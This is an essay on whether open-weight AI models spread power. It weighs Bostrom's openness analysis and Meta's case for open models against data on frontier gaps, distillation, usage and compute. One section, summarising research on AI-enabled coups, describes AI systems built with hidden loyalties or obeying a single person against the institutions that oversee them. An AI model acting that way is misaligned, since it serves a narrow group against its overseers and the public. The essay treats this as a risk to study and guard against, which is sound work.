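# Does open AI spread power? The early risk analysis, Meta's case and the evidence since

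## The two cases and the terms they use

Openness in artificial intelligence means publishing what AI research produces, such as scientific findings, program code and finished models, so that outsiders can study and use it. People in AI policy have long disputed whether openness also spreads power. If only a few firms or governments hold the most capable systems, they could keep most of the benefits and gain influence that nobody else can check. Publication gives more people access to the technology, but some of them intend harm, and a developer whose rivals all have the same technology may feel unable to slow down for the sake of safety.

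Between 2014 and 2017 a few researchers, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the University of Oxford, asked what openness would do if AI came to match or exceed human abilities. They thought openness could keep a small group from monopolising the technology, but they worried about how it would affect the race to build such AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a far more confident case for openness in July 2024 and extended it in August 2026. The early researchers wrote mostly about code and ideas, while Zuckerberg wrote about finished models, so they often mean different things by "open".

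### Weights, open models and "open source"

A modern AI model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model gives useful results. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute (computing hardware and the time spent running it), but running the finished model for one user takes far less. Anyone who has the weights can therefore use the model without paying to train it. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is a further round of training on a small set of examples.

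CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers a model open if anyone can download its weights, which makes it an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and people reach it through a product such as ChatGPT or a programming interface that connects it to other software. The owner can watch how customers use it, cut some of them off or withdraw it altogether. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers on release, because nobody can recall the copies. CSET points out that openness still comes in degrees, since developers differ in how much they publish about the training data, the code and the way they built and tested the model.

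"Open source" is an older term from software and has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains a definition under which a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity. In July 2023 Meta released the language model Llama 2 and described it as open source. The Initiative objected the same month. Its *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023) welcomed the wider access but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023), any service with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence from Meta, and nobody could use Llama 2 to train other language models. Meta's acceptable-use policy also ruled out work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure.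 The Initiative replied that some of this work might be highly beneficial and that nobody can know in advance where a technology will prove useful. The core of the Linux operating system ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because no licence prevented those uses.

A harder question than the terms of use was what a developer must release for a model to count as open source. Programmers do not write a model's weights by hand, so the weights have no source code in the ordinary sense. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. Under it, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially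 equivalent system.

Developers may keep the training data itself private where they cannot lawfully share it, as with medical records. Some critics wanted unrestricted access to all training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute AI2 were among those that passed. Llama 2, Grok from X, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Mixtral from the French company Mistral failed.

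Meta did not accept the new definition. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said, in a reply that appears in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). The Initiative's answer, in the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, was that the licences for the Llama 3 models failed even the old software definition, and that newer versions had added restrictions on people in the European Union. (In the Llama 4 licence, which a reader quoted on the Initiative's forum, the European exclusion concerns multimodal models, the ones that handle images as well as text.)

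When Zuckerberg writes "open source AI", he means open-weight models under a Meta licence. That is usually enough for someone who wants to run or alter a model, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does, because Meta does not release the training data.

### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom, who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as a technical report in 2016 and in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. Unless he specifies otherwise, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code into the public domain as soon as is practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. But he also says that openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A laboratory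 can be open about its science, code, data, safety methods, capabilities, or goals and plans, and the consequences differ.

Bostrom's list does not include weights, which makes the paper harder to apply to Llama. Releasing weights gives away a finished capability, which publishing algorithms alone does not do, but it may disclose very little about how to build the next model. His conclusions apply to open-weight models only where the same mechanism is at work.

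Bostrom finds the near-term effects of openness fairly simple. One person's use of software or knowledge leaves no less of it for anyone else, so giving it away spreads existing techniques at little cost. Over a somewhat longer period, companies that cannot keep their ideas to themselves may invest less in developing new ones. His best guess is that a laboratory that chooses to be open still speeds progress, but he cannot tell whether progress would speed up or slow down if law or custom pushed every developer towards openness.

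Most of the paper concerns the long term, when AI reaches or passes the human level. Bostrom identifies two problems for that period. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions these systems empower use them for the common good. Openness affects both problems through three pathways.

**Faster progress** would bring the benefits of AI sooner and might let advanced AI prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. It would also leave less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom reasons that safety research is likely to be fairly open anyway, so extra openness would help it less than it would help the rest of the field. He gives this pathway little weight because he doubts that a bit more openness would change the speed of AI development very much.

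**A closer race.** If everyone has the same algorithms or code, the leader's remaining advantages are mainly compute and data. More developers then work near the frontier (the level of the most capable systems at the time), and the leader's margin shrinks. Bostrom supposes that a control method needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a comfortable lead can take those six months, but in a tight race the delay would let someone less careful take the lead. A safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

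The closer race also makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, an outcome OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they aimed to prevent. It also reduces the chance of a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might represent everyone or only a few. Without a singleton, he fears, the world may be unable to cope with a technology that makes attack cheap and defence ruinously expensive.

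Bostrom is less sure whether openness helps the small or the already powerful. If hardware is the bottleneck, people who already have wealth and political power will tend to have more influence over the future, because money buys computers. If the bottleneck is a missing idea, openness favours small groups. He explains why in a footnote, using a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that an AI requires *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. A person working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* people finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the person working alone.

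Suppose the rate is 0.1, the period is one year and the team has ten members. If only one idea is missing, the team is about 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to succeed. This resembles an open world, in which a shared stock of knowledge lacks one last insight. If five ideas are missing, as might happen in a secretive world where each group must discover everything for itself, the team is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed.

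**Wider engagement.** Outsiders can work on a system's safety only if they know enough about it. Bostrom thinks their help may matter more for safety than for performance, because developers get frequent feedback on whether their system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety as a public good. A laboratory that is open about its plans and capabilities also gives governments and the public time to prepare, and it can do this without publishing code.

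Bostrom concludes that in the near term "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". He judges the long term mainly by existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. By that standard, the closer race is bad for the control problem, since it takes away the leader's ability to pause or accept weaker performance. Its net effect on the political problem also "seems to be negative". He finds a lower chance of monopoly attractive but thinks a lower chance of a singleton might be catastrophic.

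He recommends partial openness. Sharing safety techniques is "unambiguously good", at least if it does not reveal too much else, and openness about values, goals and governance is generally welcome. Openness about capabilities helps society to prepare, but in one simple model of the race it makes matters worse. Science and code might be open in the early years and closed later.

The negative judgement on the closer race depends on whose interests count. In note 23, Bostrom says that someone who gives priority to people alive now over future generations has more reason to favour a close race. A civilisation with superintelligent AI could be so wealthy that even a small share would satisfy nearly all of an individual's wants. Getting some share therefore matters most to that individual, and a close race makes a wide distribution more likely. Faster progress also looks better from this standpoint,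 because more people alive now would live to see the benefits.

Much of this framework comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The paper refers readers to it for the control and political problems, and for the worry that competition could multiply digital minds until they live at bare subsistence. The book explains why losing control of advanced AI could be disastrous, and the paper adds the question of how publication affects that danger.

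In *Clopen AI*, a short survey of the debate for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) takes a similar middle position, writing that complete secrecy and complete openness both "seem really bad". Krakovna separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. Krakovna argues that papers and data are safer to share than code because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them, and that releasing all the code for an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) before anyone had tested and safeguarded it would be extremely unsafe. Krakovna suggests publishing the code that specifies what the system is trying to achieve, but withholding the code that makes it good at achieving that goal, and asks the leading companies to agree on joint guidelines.

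Bostrom does not appear to have explicitly revised his verdict on openness, but his later work addresses the same concerns in other ways. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes to spread influence over AGI by letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build it, under rules that governments set. This would distribute ownership widely while allowing the technology to stay secret.

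In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the standpoint of people alive today, as in note 23, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting in return for much longer lives. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He had said that a close race would rule out such a pause, so accepting a high risk does not necessarily favour a close race. He left the analysis in terms of existential risk for future work, which, he wrote in the preface to the paper's forum version, "might never get done".

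### Meta's case

Zuckerberg published his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, alongside a new family of models, Llama 3.1. He begins with the history of operating systems. Large companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which cost less and which anyone could alter, eventually overtook them. He expects AI to develop the same way, and argues that this would be good for developers, for Meta and for the world.

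He argues that developers want to adapt models to their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines, run models cheaply and avoid depending on a supplier who can change the terms. Meta also wants to avoid such dependence, after years of building its apps under Apple's rules. It can afford to give models away because selling access to them is not its business. He says the world benefits because more people get to use AI and power does not collect in a few companies.

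Zuckerberg begins the letter's safety argument by distinguishing unintentional from intentional harm. Unintentional harm is damage that nobody running the system wanted, from bad health advice to the catastrophes that concerned Bostrom. Zuckerberg thinks open models should be safer in this respect because many people can examine them.

On intentional harm, he distinguishes attackers by size. Individuals and small groups would face governments and large institutions that have models of the same generation and far more compute to run them on. He adds that a model's danger should be judged against what a person could quickly find with a search engine. He doubts that closed models would stop hostile states, since their spies could steal the weights. He would rather the United States build a strong open ecosystem, with its leading companies working closely with the government.

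A year later he sounded more guarded. Nolan (2025) reported his remarks under the headline *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which makes "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He argues that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. He thinks it is better to give superintelligence to everyone and let people and institutions check one another.

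He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would reach fairer results than they do today. He applies the same reasoning to computer security, business competition and AI itself, where many agents serving different people would keep any one system from dominating.

Bostrom treats control of AI as a technical problem, separate from the political one. Zuckerberg calls the hope of perfecting a single benevolent system "fundamentally flawed" and turns control largely into a question of who holds power over whom. He keeps the goal of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the right goals, but defines it as an agent's loyalty to its own user. He reasons that billions of people will adopt such agents only if they can trust them, so by the time they have done so the alignment problem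 will "by definition" be solved. He admits one serious threat to the balance of power, which is that a self-improving system could come to command more effective computing power than everyone else combined. He argues that Meta and like-minded companies must therefore build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals.

Open-weight models are only a part of this programme. Most of the distribution that Meta promises would come through free or cheap agents that it offers to billions of people. With such a service, the company keeps the power to choose the model and change it. Zuckerberg also promises to "resume releasing some open source models soon" and opposes restrictions on existing ones.

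Seven causal steps decide how far openness spreads power and whether it does so safely. The early analysts and Meta describe them as follows.

| Causal step | The early analysis | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Open models stay near the frontier and many people use them | Bostrom: shared code and algorithms let more developers work near the state of the art | 2024 letter: Llama has caught up with the best closed models and should soon lead. 2026 essay: open models will make up a large share of AI use worldwide |
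| Having the technology gives people power even where compute is unequal | Bostrom: once code is common property, compute and perhaps data matter more, which may favour those who are already rich and powerful | 2026 essay: Meta will offer free versions and build enough compute for everyone |
| Outsiders make AI safer and can oversee its makers | Bostrom: outsiders can correct developers' bias about safety, and oversight needs openness about plans more than about code | 2024 letter: systems that many people can examine are safer |
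| Release adds little to what malicious people can do | Krakovna: releasing all the code of an untested AGI would be extremely unsafe | 2024 letter: the comparison should be with what a search engine already offers. 2026 essay: strategy should change if harmful examples emerge |
| Many holders of strong AI keep one another in check | Bostrom: doubtful, since systems built on shared designs may share a flaw, and some technologies may favour attack | 2026 essay: this balance is the foundation of safety, and defenders will have more compute |
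| Openness tightens the race and removes the option of pausing | Bostrom: probably, and this is a main argument against openness about code and science | 2026 essay: a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead, though a longer lead might leave time for safety work |
| Developers remain open when the stakes rise | Bostrom: openness that a developer can reverse is no credible promise to share | 2024 letter: giving models away does not undercut Meta's business. 2026 essay: "some" releases will resume |

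## How close open models stay to the best closed ones, and who uses them

Bostrom expected openness to bring more developers close to the frontier, which would make a monopoly on advanced AI less likely. He quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who argued that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have "AI superpower".

To spread power, open models only have to be close enough to the best closed ones, and widely enough used, that the leading company cannot set any price it likes or decide alone who gets the technology.

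In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg expected Llama to become the most advanced family of models in the industry from 2025, and most developers to start using mainly open source. Meta was close to the lead when he wrote this. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

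Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and did not take the lead. A year later Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Spark, but kept it closed. Muse Spark scored 155 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158 a month earlier. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that the company might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short. Other companies' open models did stay near the frontier.

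### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually express the frontier gap as the time between the first closed model reaching some level of ability and the first open-weight model reaching it. Suppose an open model's weights appear on day *D* and the model scores *S* on a test. If a closed model first scored at least *S* on day *T*, the gap is *D* − *T*.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 130 days behind in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight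 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap at launch therefore understates how far behind open models usually are, because it shrinks with each release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. It also doesn't show how long open models will take to catch up with the current leader. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's scale, 93 days after a closed model first reached that score. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows when an open model will reach that.

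*How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team behind the coding test WeirdML, uses another method. It takes 17 benchmarks and divides each scale into steps, usually of five percentage points. The gap for each step is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. When an open model passes several steps at once, closed models will have passed some of them much earlier than others. The method therefore tends to produce longer gaps than a comparison of whole models, so the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable.

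Two government bodies also run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates models' overall ability from a set of benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's April 2026 model.

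*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at computer security. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, although AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, the next model in the series.

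| Date | Who made the estimate | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Several separate benchmarks | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch's combined index | 3 months on average |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI, as Digital Watch reported | DeepSeek V4, overall | About 8 months |
| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
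| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch's combined index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis' progress index | About 3 months |

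The gap between open models and the best closed ones is smaller than it was in 2023, but it has not narrowed steadily. On the WeirdML benchmark, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew. In computer security, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but then found that it had narrowed.

In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword drew a trend line through one benchmark and projected that the gap between open models and the best closed ones would reach zero on 3 December. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) was partly a joke, and it also showed that the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed near five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the gap was 93 days.

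A more serious claim of parity came in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, in a ranking by the testing company Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Broader tests showed a wider gap. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when Moonshot released its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows it well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on professional office work, and The Decoder reported that it also trailed clearly at breaking into software.

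### Why the real gap is probably larger

Developers can train on the questions in public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web. This raises a model's score more than its ability. If makers of open models do this more than makers of closed ones, public tests will make the gap between their models look too small. In the WeirdML team's figures, open models trail closed ones by nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

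CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, the model scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78. The developer, Z.ai, had placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models for coding, but on the private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both. The gap may be wider on the private test partly because that test is harder, since strong models' scores bunch together near the top of an easier test.

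Other errors make the gap look too large. People who run private tests often test open models through an outside hosting company, and a faulty installation there can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers. OpenAI paid for one of the private mathematics benchmarks in the WeirdML team's sample and has seen most of the problems, which may have helped its models. These errors are hard to measure, but they probably don't explain all of the difference between public and private results.

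No benchmark can correct for the time a company keeps a model private before releasing it. Nearly all these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Most of the figures therefore include only the time open developers take to match a model after its release, and leave out the time outsiders waited before then.

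A fair estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is three to four months for everyday text and coding work. For long or unfamiliar tasks, six to ten months seems more accurate. Both figures fit Bostrom's expectation that several developers would work near the state of the art, but not Zuckerberg's expectation that an open model would lead.

### Distillation

Companies that are behind can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to give similar answers. These answers are ready-made examples of good work, so the developer avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. The new model still needs sound basic training of its own, and it usually remains somewhat weaker than the original at the skills it copies.

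Companies also routinely distill their own models. Nolan reported that Meta used distillation to make Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, from its larger Muse Spark.

Developers that follow the leaders can come close to them with far less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, which it labels speculative. On these estimates, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index with less than a tenth of the training compute. Better algorithms and published research also reduce the computing needed to catch up, so these figures cannot show how much of the saving came from distillation.

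Distillation became a political dispute in 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using it, and the Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that use it to extract the abilities of American models. Zuckerberg disagreed, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and said that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself. But Meta's own Llama 2 licence had forbidden people to use the model to train other language models.

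Both sides have commercial reasons for their views, as Anthropic sells access to a leading model and Meta has been trying to catch up. Distillation makes selling access to a model a partial release of it, because anyone who can buy enough answers can copy some of the model's ability. A ban on distillation that worked would probably widen the gap. But if distillation stays easy, the leading companies have a reason to keep their strongest models off the market, which would leave outsiders unable to use them even if they paid.

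It also means that openness doesn't fully explain the number of companies near the frontier. Some of the best open models may be good partly because they learned from closed ones. A developer that learns from a closed model can follow it closely but will find it hard to overtake.

### Who uses open models

Meta dominated open-weight AI in late 2024. People had downloaded its Llama models more than 600 million times, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that over 90 per cent of the open models in use derived from Llama.

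In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between June 2020 and August 2025. The large American companies' share of downloads fell sharply, while the shares of unaffiliated developers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies rose. In the last year of the data, Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads and American ones for just under 16. Longpre and colleagues warned that DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, might concentrate the market again. They also found that developers were disclosing less about their training data.

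Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one copy may serve millions of people and an automatic test may download the same file every night. Traffic figures measure use more directly, and the largest public source of them is OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Open-weight models handled roughly a third of it by late 2025. Chinese open models' share of the traffic rose from little more than 1 per cent in some weeks of late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. More than half of the open models' traffic was role-play and storytelling, and programming came second.

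By August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google that month as the developer with the most requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Open models were also doing more valuable work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reported that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks customers pay Anthropic to do.

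OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, so its data probably overstate open models' share of the whole market. Most people who use AI do so through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and large companies often buy directly from a model's owner. Neither kind of use passes through OpenRouter. The data also leave out people who run open models on their own machines, which biases the figures in the other direction. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion, so much of the paid work still goes to closed models.

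Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, also surveyed about 1,400 developers with the research firm SlashData. Seventy-nine per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, meaning a working product or service. Only 17 per cent of developers complained that open models performed too poorly. More named infrastructure costs, security and compliance worries, or maintenance work.

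Zuckerberg's second forecast therefore looks half right. Most developers in Mozilla's survey use open models, but the survey does not show that most rely mainly on them, and the open models they use are mostly not Meta's.

Price is a large part of open models' appeal. On security tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The difference is smaller for the strongest open models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reports that Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. In August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled the price of its models' output, which Mozilla records as the first rise in an open model's list price. When a model's weights are public, customers can respond to a price rise by switching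 to another company that runs the same model, an option that customers of closed models don't have.

Small organisations have gained things that no large company was likely to offer them. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These models are far from the frontier, but more capable ones can also run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best systems of no more than a year earlier. Many people can therefore own and run a model with fairly recent capabilities, though the best models still need far more hardware than most of them have.

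### China and the case against closing

Zuckerberg doubted that closed models could be kept from foreign spies. He therefore argued in the 2024 letter that if American companies kept their models closed, a few large firms and America's adversaries would have the leading models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without.

Events have provided a partial test, because the leading American companies did keep their strongest models closed. China came close to the frontier anyway. It did not need stolen weights for this, since Chinese companies trained models of their own, with some help from distillation if Anthropic's accusation is right. The remaining gap is even mild evidence that China has not routinely stolen the best American weights, as a company with a copy would have no reason to be months behind. (A government that had stolen them might of course keep quiet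 about it.)

But start-ups and universities still had open models to use because Chinese companies supplied them, which the letter did not predict. In 2025, CAISI judged that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security but were helping to drive a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. That November, after testing a Moonshot model, CAISI reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier.

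American open models also helped China. Goldman cites a November 2024 Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Chinese companies now publish stronger models than that version, so Meta withholding Llama would have made little difference after 2025, though it might have mattered earlier.

The letter was right that closing American models would not keep China far behind, but it was wrong, or at least premature, about who would lose access. American companies' decision to close their models mattered much less to users once several Chinese companies were publishing capable open ones. It would have been decisive if a few American companies had been the only source.

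This spreads power, but unevenly. A university that downloads GLM-5.3 can keep using it whatever Z.ai or either government does. But it has no influence over whether there will be a next version or what it will be like. CAISI also found that censorship in DeepSeek's models could be a risk for people who build on them. Zuckerberg has changed his argument accordingly. In August 2026 he opposed restrictions on foreign open models and said that American ones should become the best in the world. By Raschka's figures, American open models are about three months behind Chinese ones.

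### Models that nobody else can use

All this concerns models that companies sell or give away. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what a small group could do with models it keeps to itself. In the past, anyone trying to seize a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and failed if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do their work would weaken that check.

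The paper describes three dangers. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. And a few people could have exclusive access to the models that are best at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. Exclusive access is more dangerous if AI comes to do most AI research, because a group with the best system could use it to build the next one and turn a small lead into a large one.

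Exclusive access already happens for ordinary reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help. It gave access only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities arrived about five months later.

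Open models therefore ended the period of exclusive access after five months, but they did not prevent it. Anthropic used that time for defence, but a group with other intentions could have spent it collecting flaws that nobody else knew about, and a coup might take less than five months. Bostrom had described a milder form of the problem, in which the originator of an idea may enjoy a temporary monopoly even after publishing it freely, because copying it takes time and effort.

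A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. One common measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a person. If that length doubles every *d* months and open models are *L* months behind, the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a factor of 1.74. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month while the lag stayed the same, the factor would be about 21, and open models would be much less able to counter whoever held the best system.

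AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before everyone can exploit them. Narrowing the gap would shorten the time that a small group has a capability to itself, but defenders would lose the same amount of time to prepare.

Open models that trail by some months thus protect well against a lasting monopoly, because they give customers an alternative and limit what a company can charge. They protect much less against a sudden seizure of power by people inside a leading laboratory or government, who may hold models that outsiders do not know about and have far more computers to run them. They also do not remove the danger of hidden loyalties, since a developer could build one into a model before publishing it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest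 capabilities with several independent parties and tell outsiders what their systems can do, both of which a laboratory could do without releasing any weights.

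## Computing power as the bottleneck that openness leaves in place

Two people with identical weights can have very unequal power if one owns a desktop computer and the other a hundred thousand specialised chips. The owner of the chips can run more copies of the model and more of the experiments that lead to a better one. Because computing power matters more once everyone has the same algorithms, Bostrom thought openness might leave influence with those who already have money and political power.

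### Chips or ideas

Bostrom expected influence to follow existing wealth because compute was "fairly widely distributed (including internationally)", money could buy it, and governments could control it to some extent. Breakthroughs in algorithms depend more on luck. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computers.

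He thought this could also count in favour of openness. Some people would rather leave advanced AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens, in proportion to what they already have, than to whichever laboratory happens to succeed. They have a reason to want control to depend on hardware, and therefore to favour openness. But openness would then protect the existing distribution of power against a newcomer, which is not what most people mean by spreading power.

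If the bottleneck is a missing idea instead, openness favours small groups. Bostrom could not tell which bottleneck would apply. In the earlier example of his footnote model, a lone researcher has about a 0.095 probability of finding any given idea, and a team of ten has about a 0.63 probability. The team is about 290 times as likely to succeed when three ideas are missing, but only about 6.6 times as likely when one is missing.

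With one idea missing, ten people working separately are together exactly as likely to find it as a company with ten researchers. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which is again 0.63. With three ideas missing and no sharing, the chance that at least one of the ten finds all three is under 1 per cent. In this model, a large organisation gains from size only because its members share ideas that outsiders lack, and openness removes that advantage.

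The model simplifies a great deal. It treats all ideas as equally hard and independent, although one discovery often leads to the next. It also assumes that all researchers are equally good and that teams share everything effortlessly. It gives the chance of finishing within a period, not the chance of finishing first.

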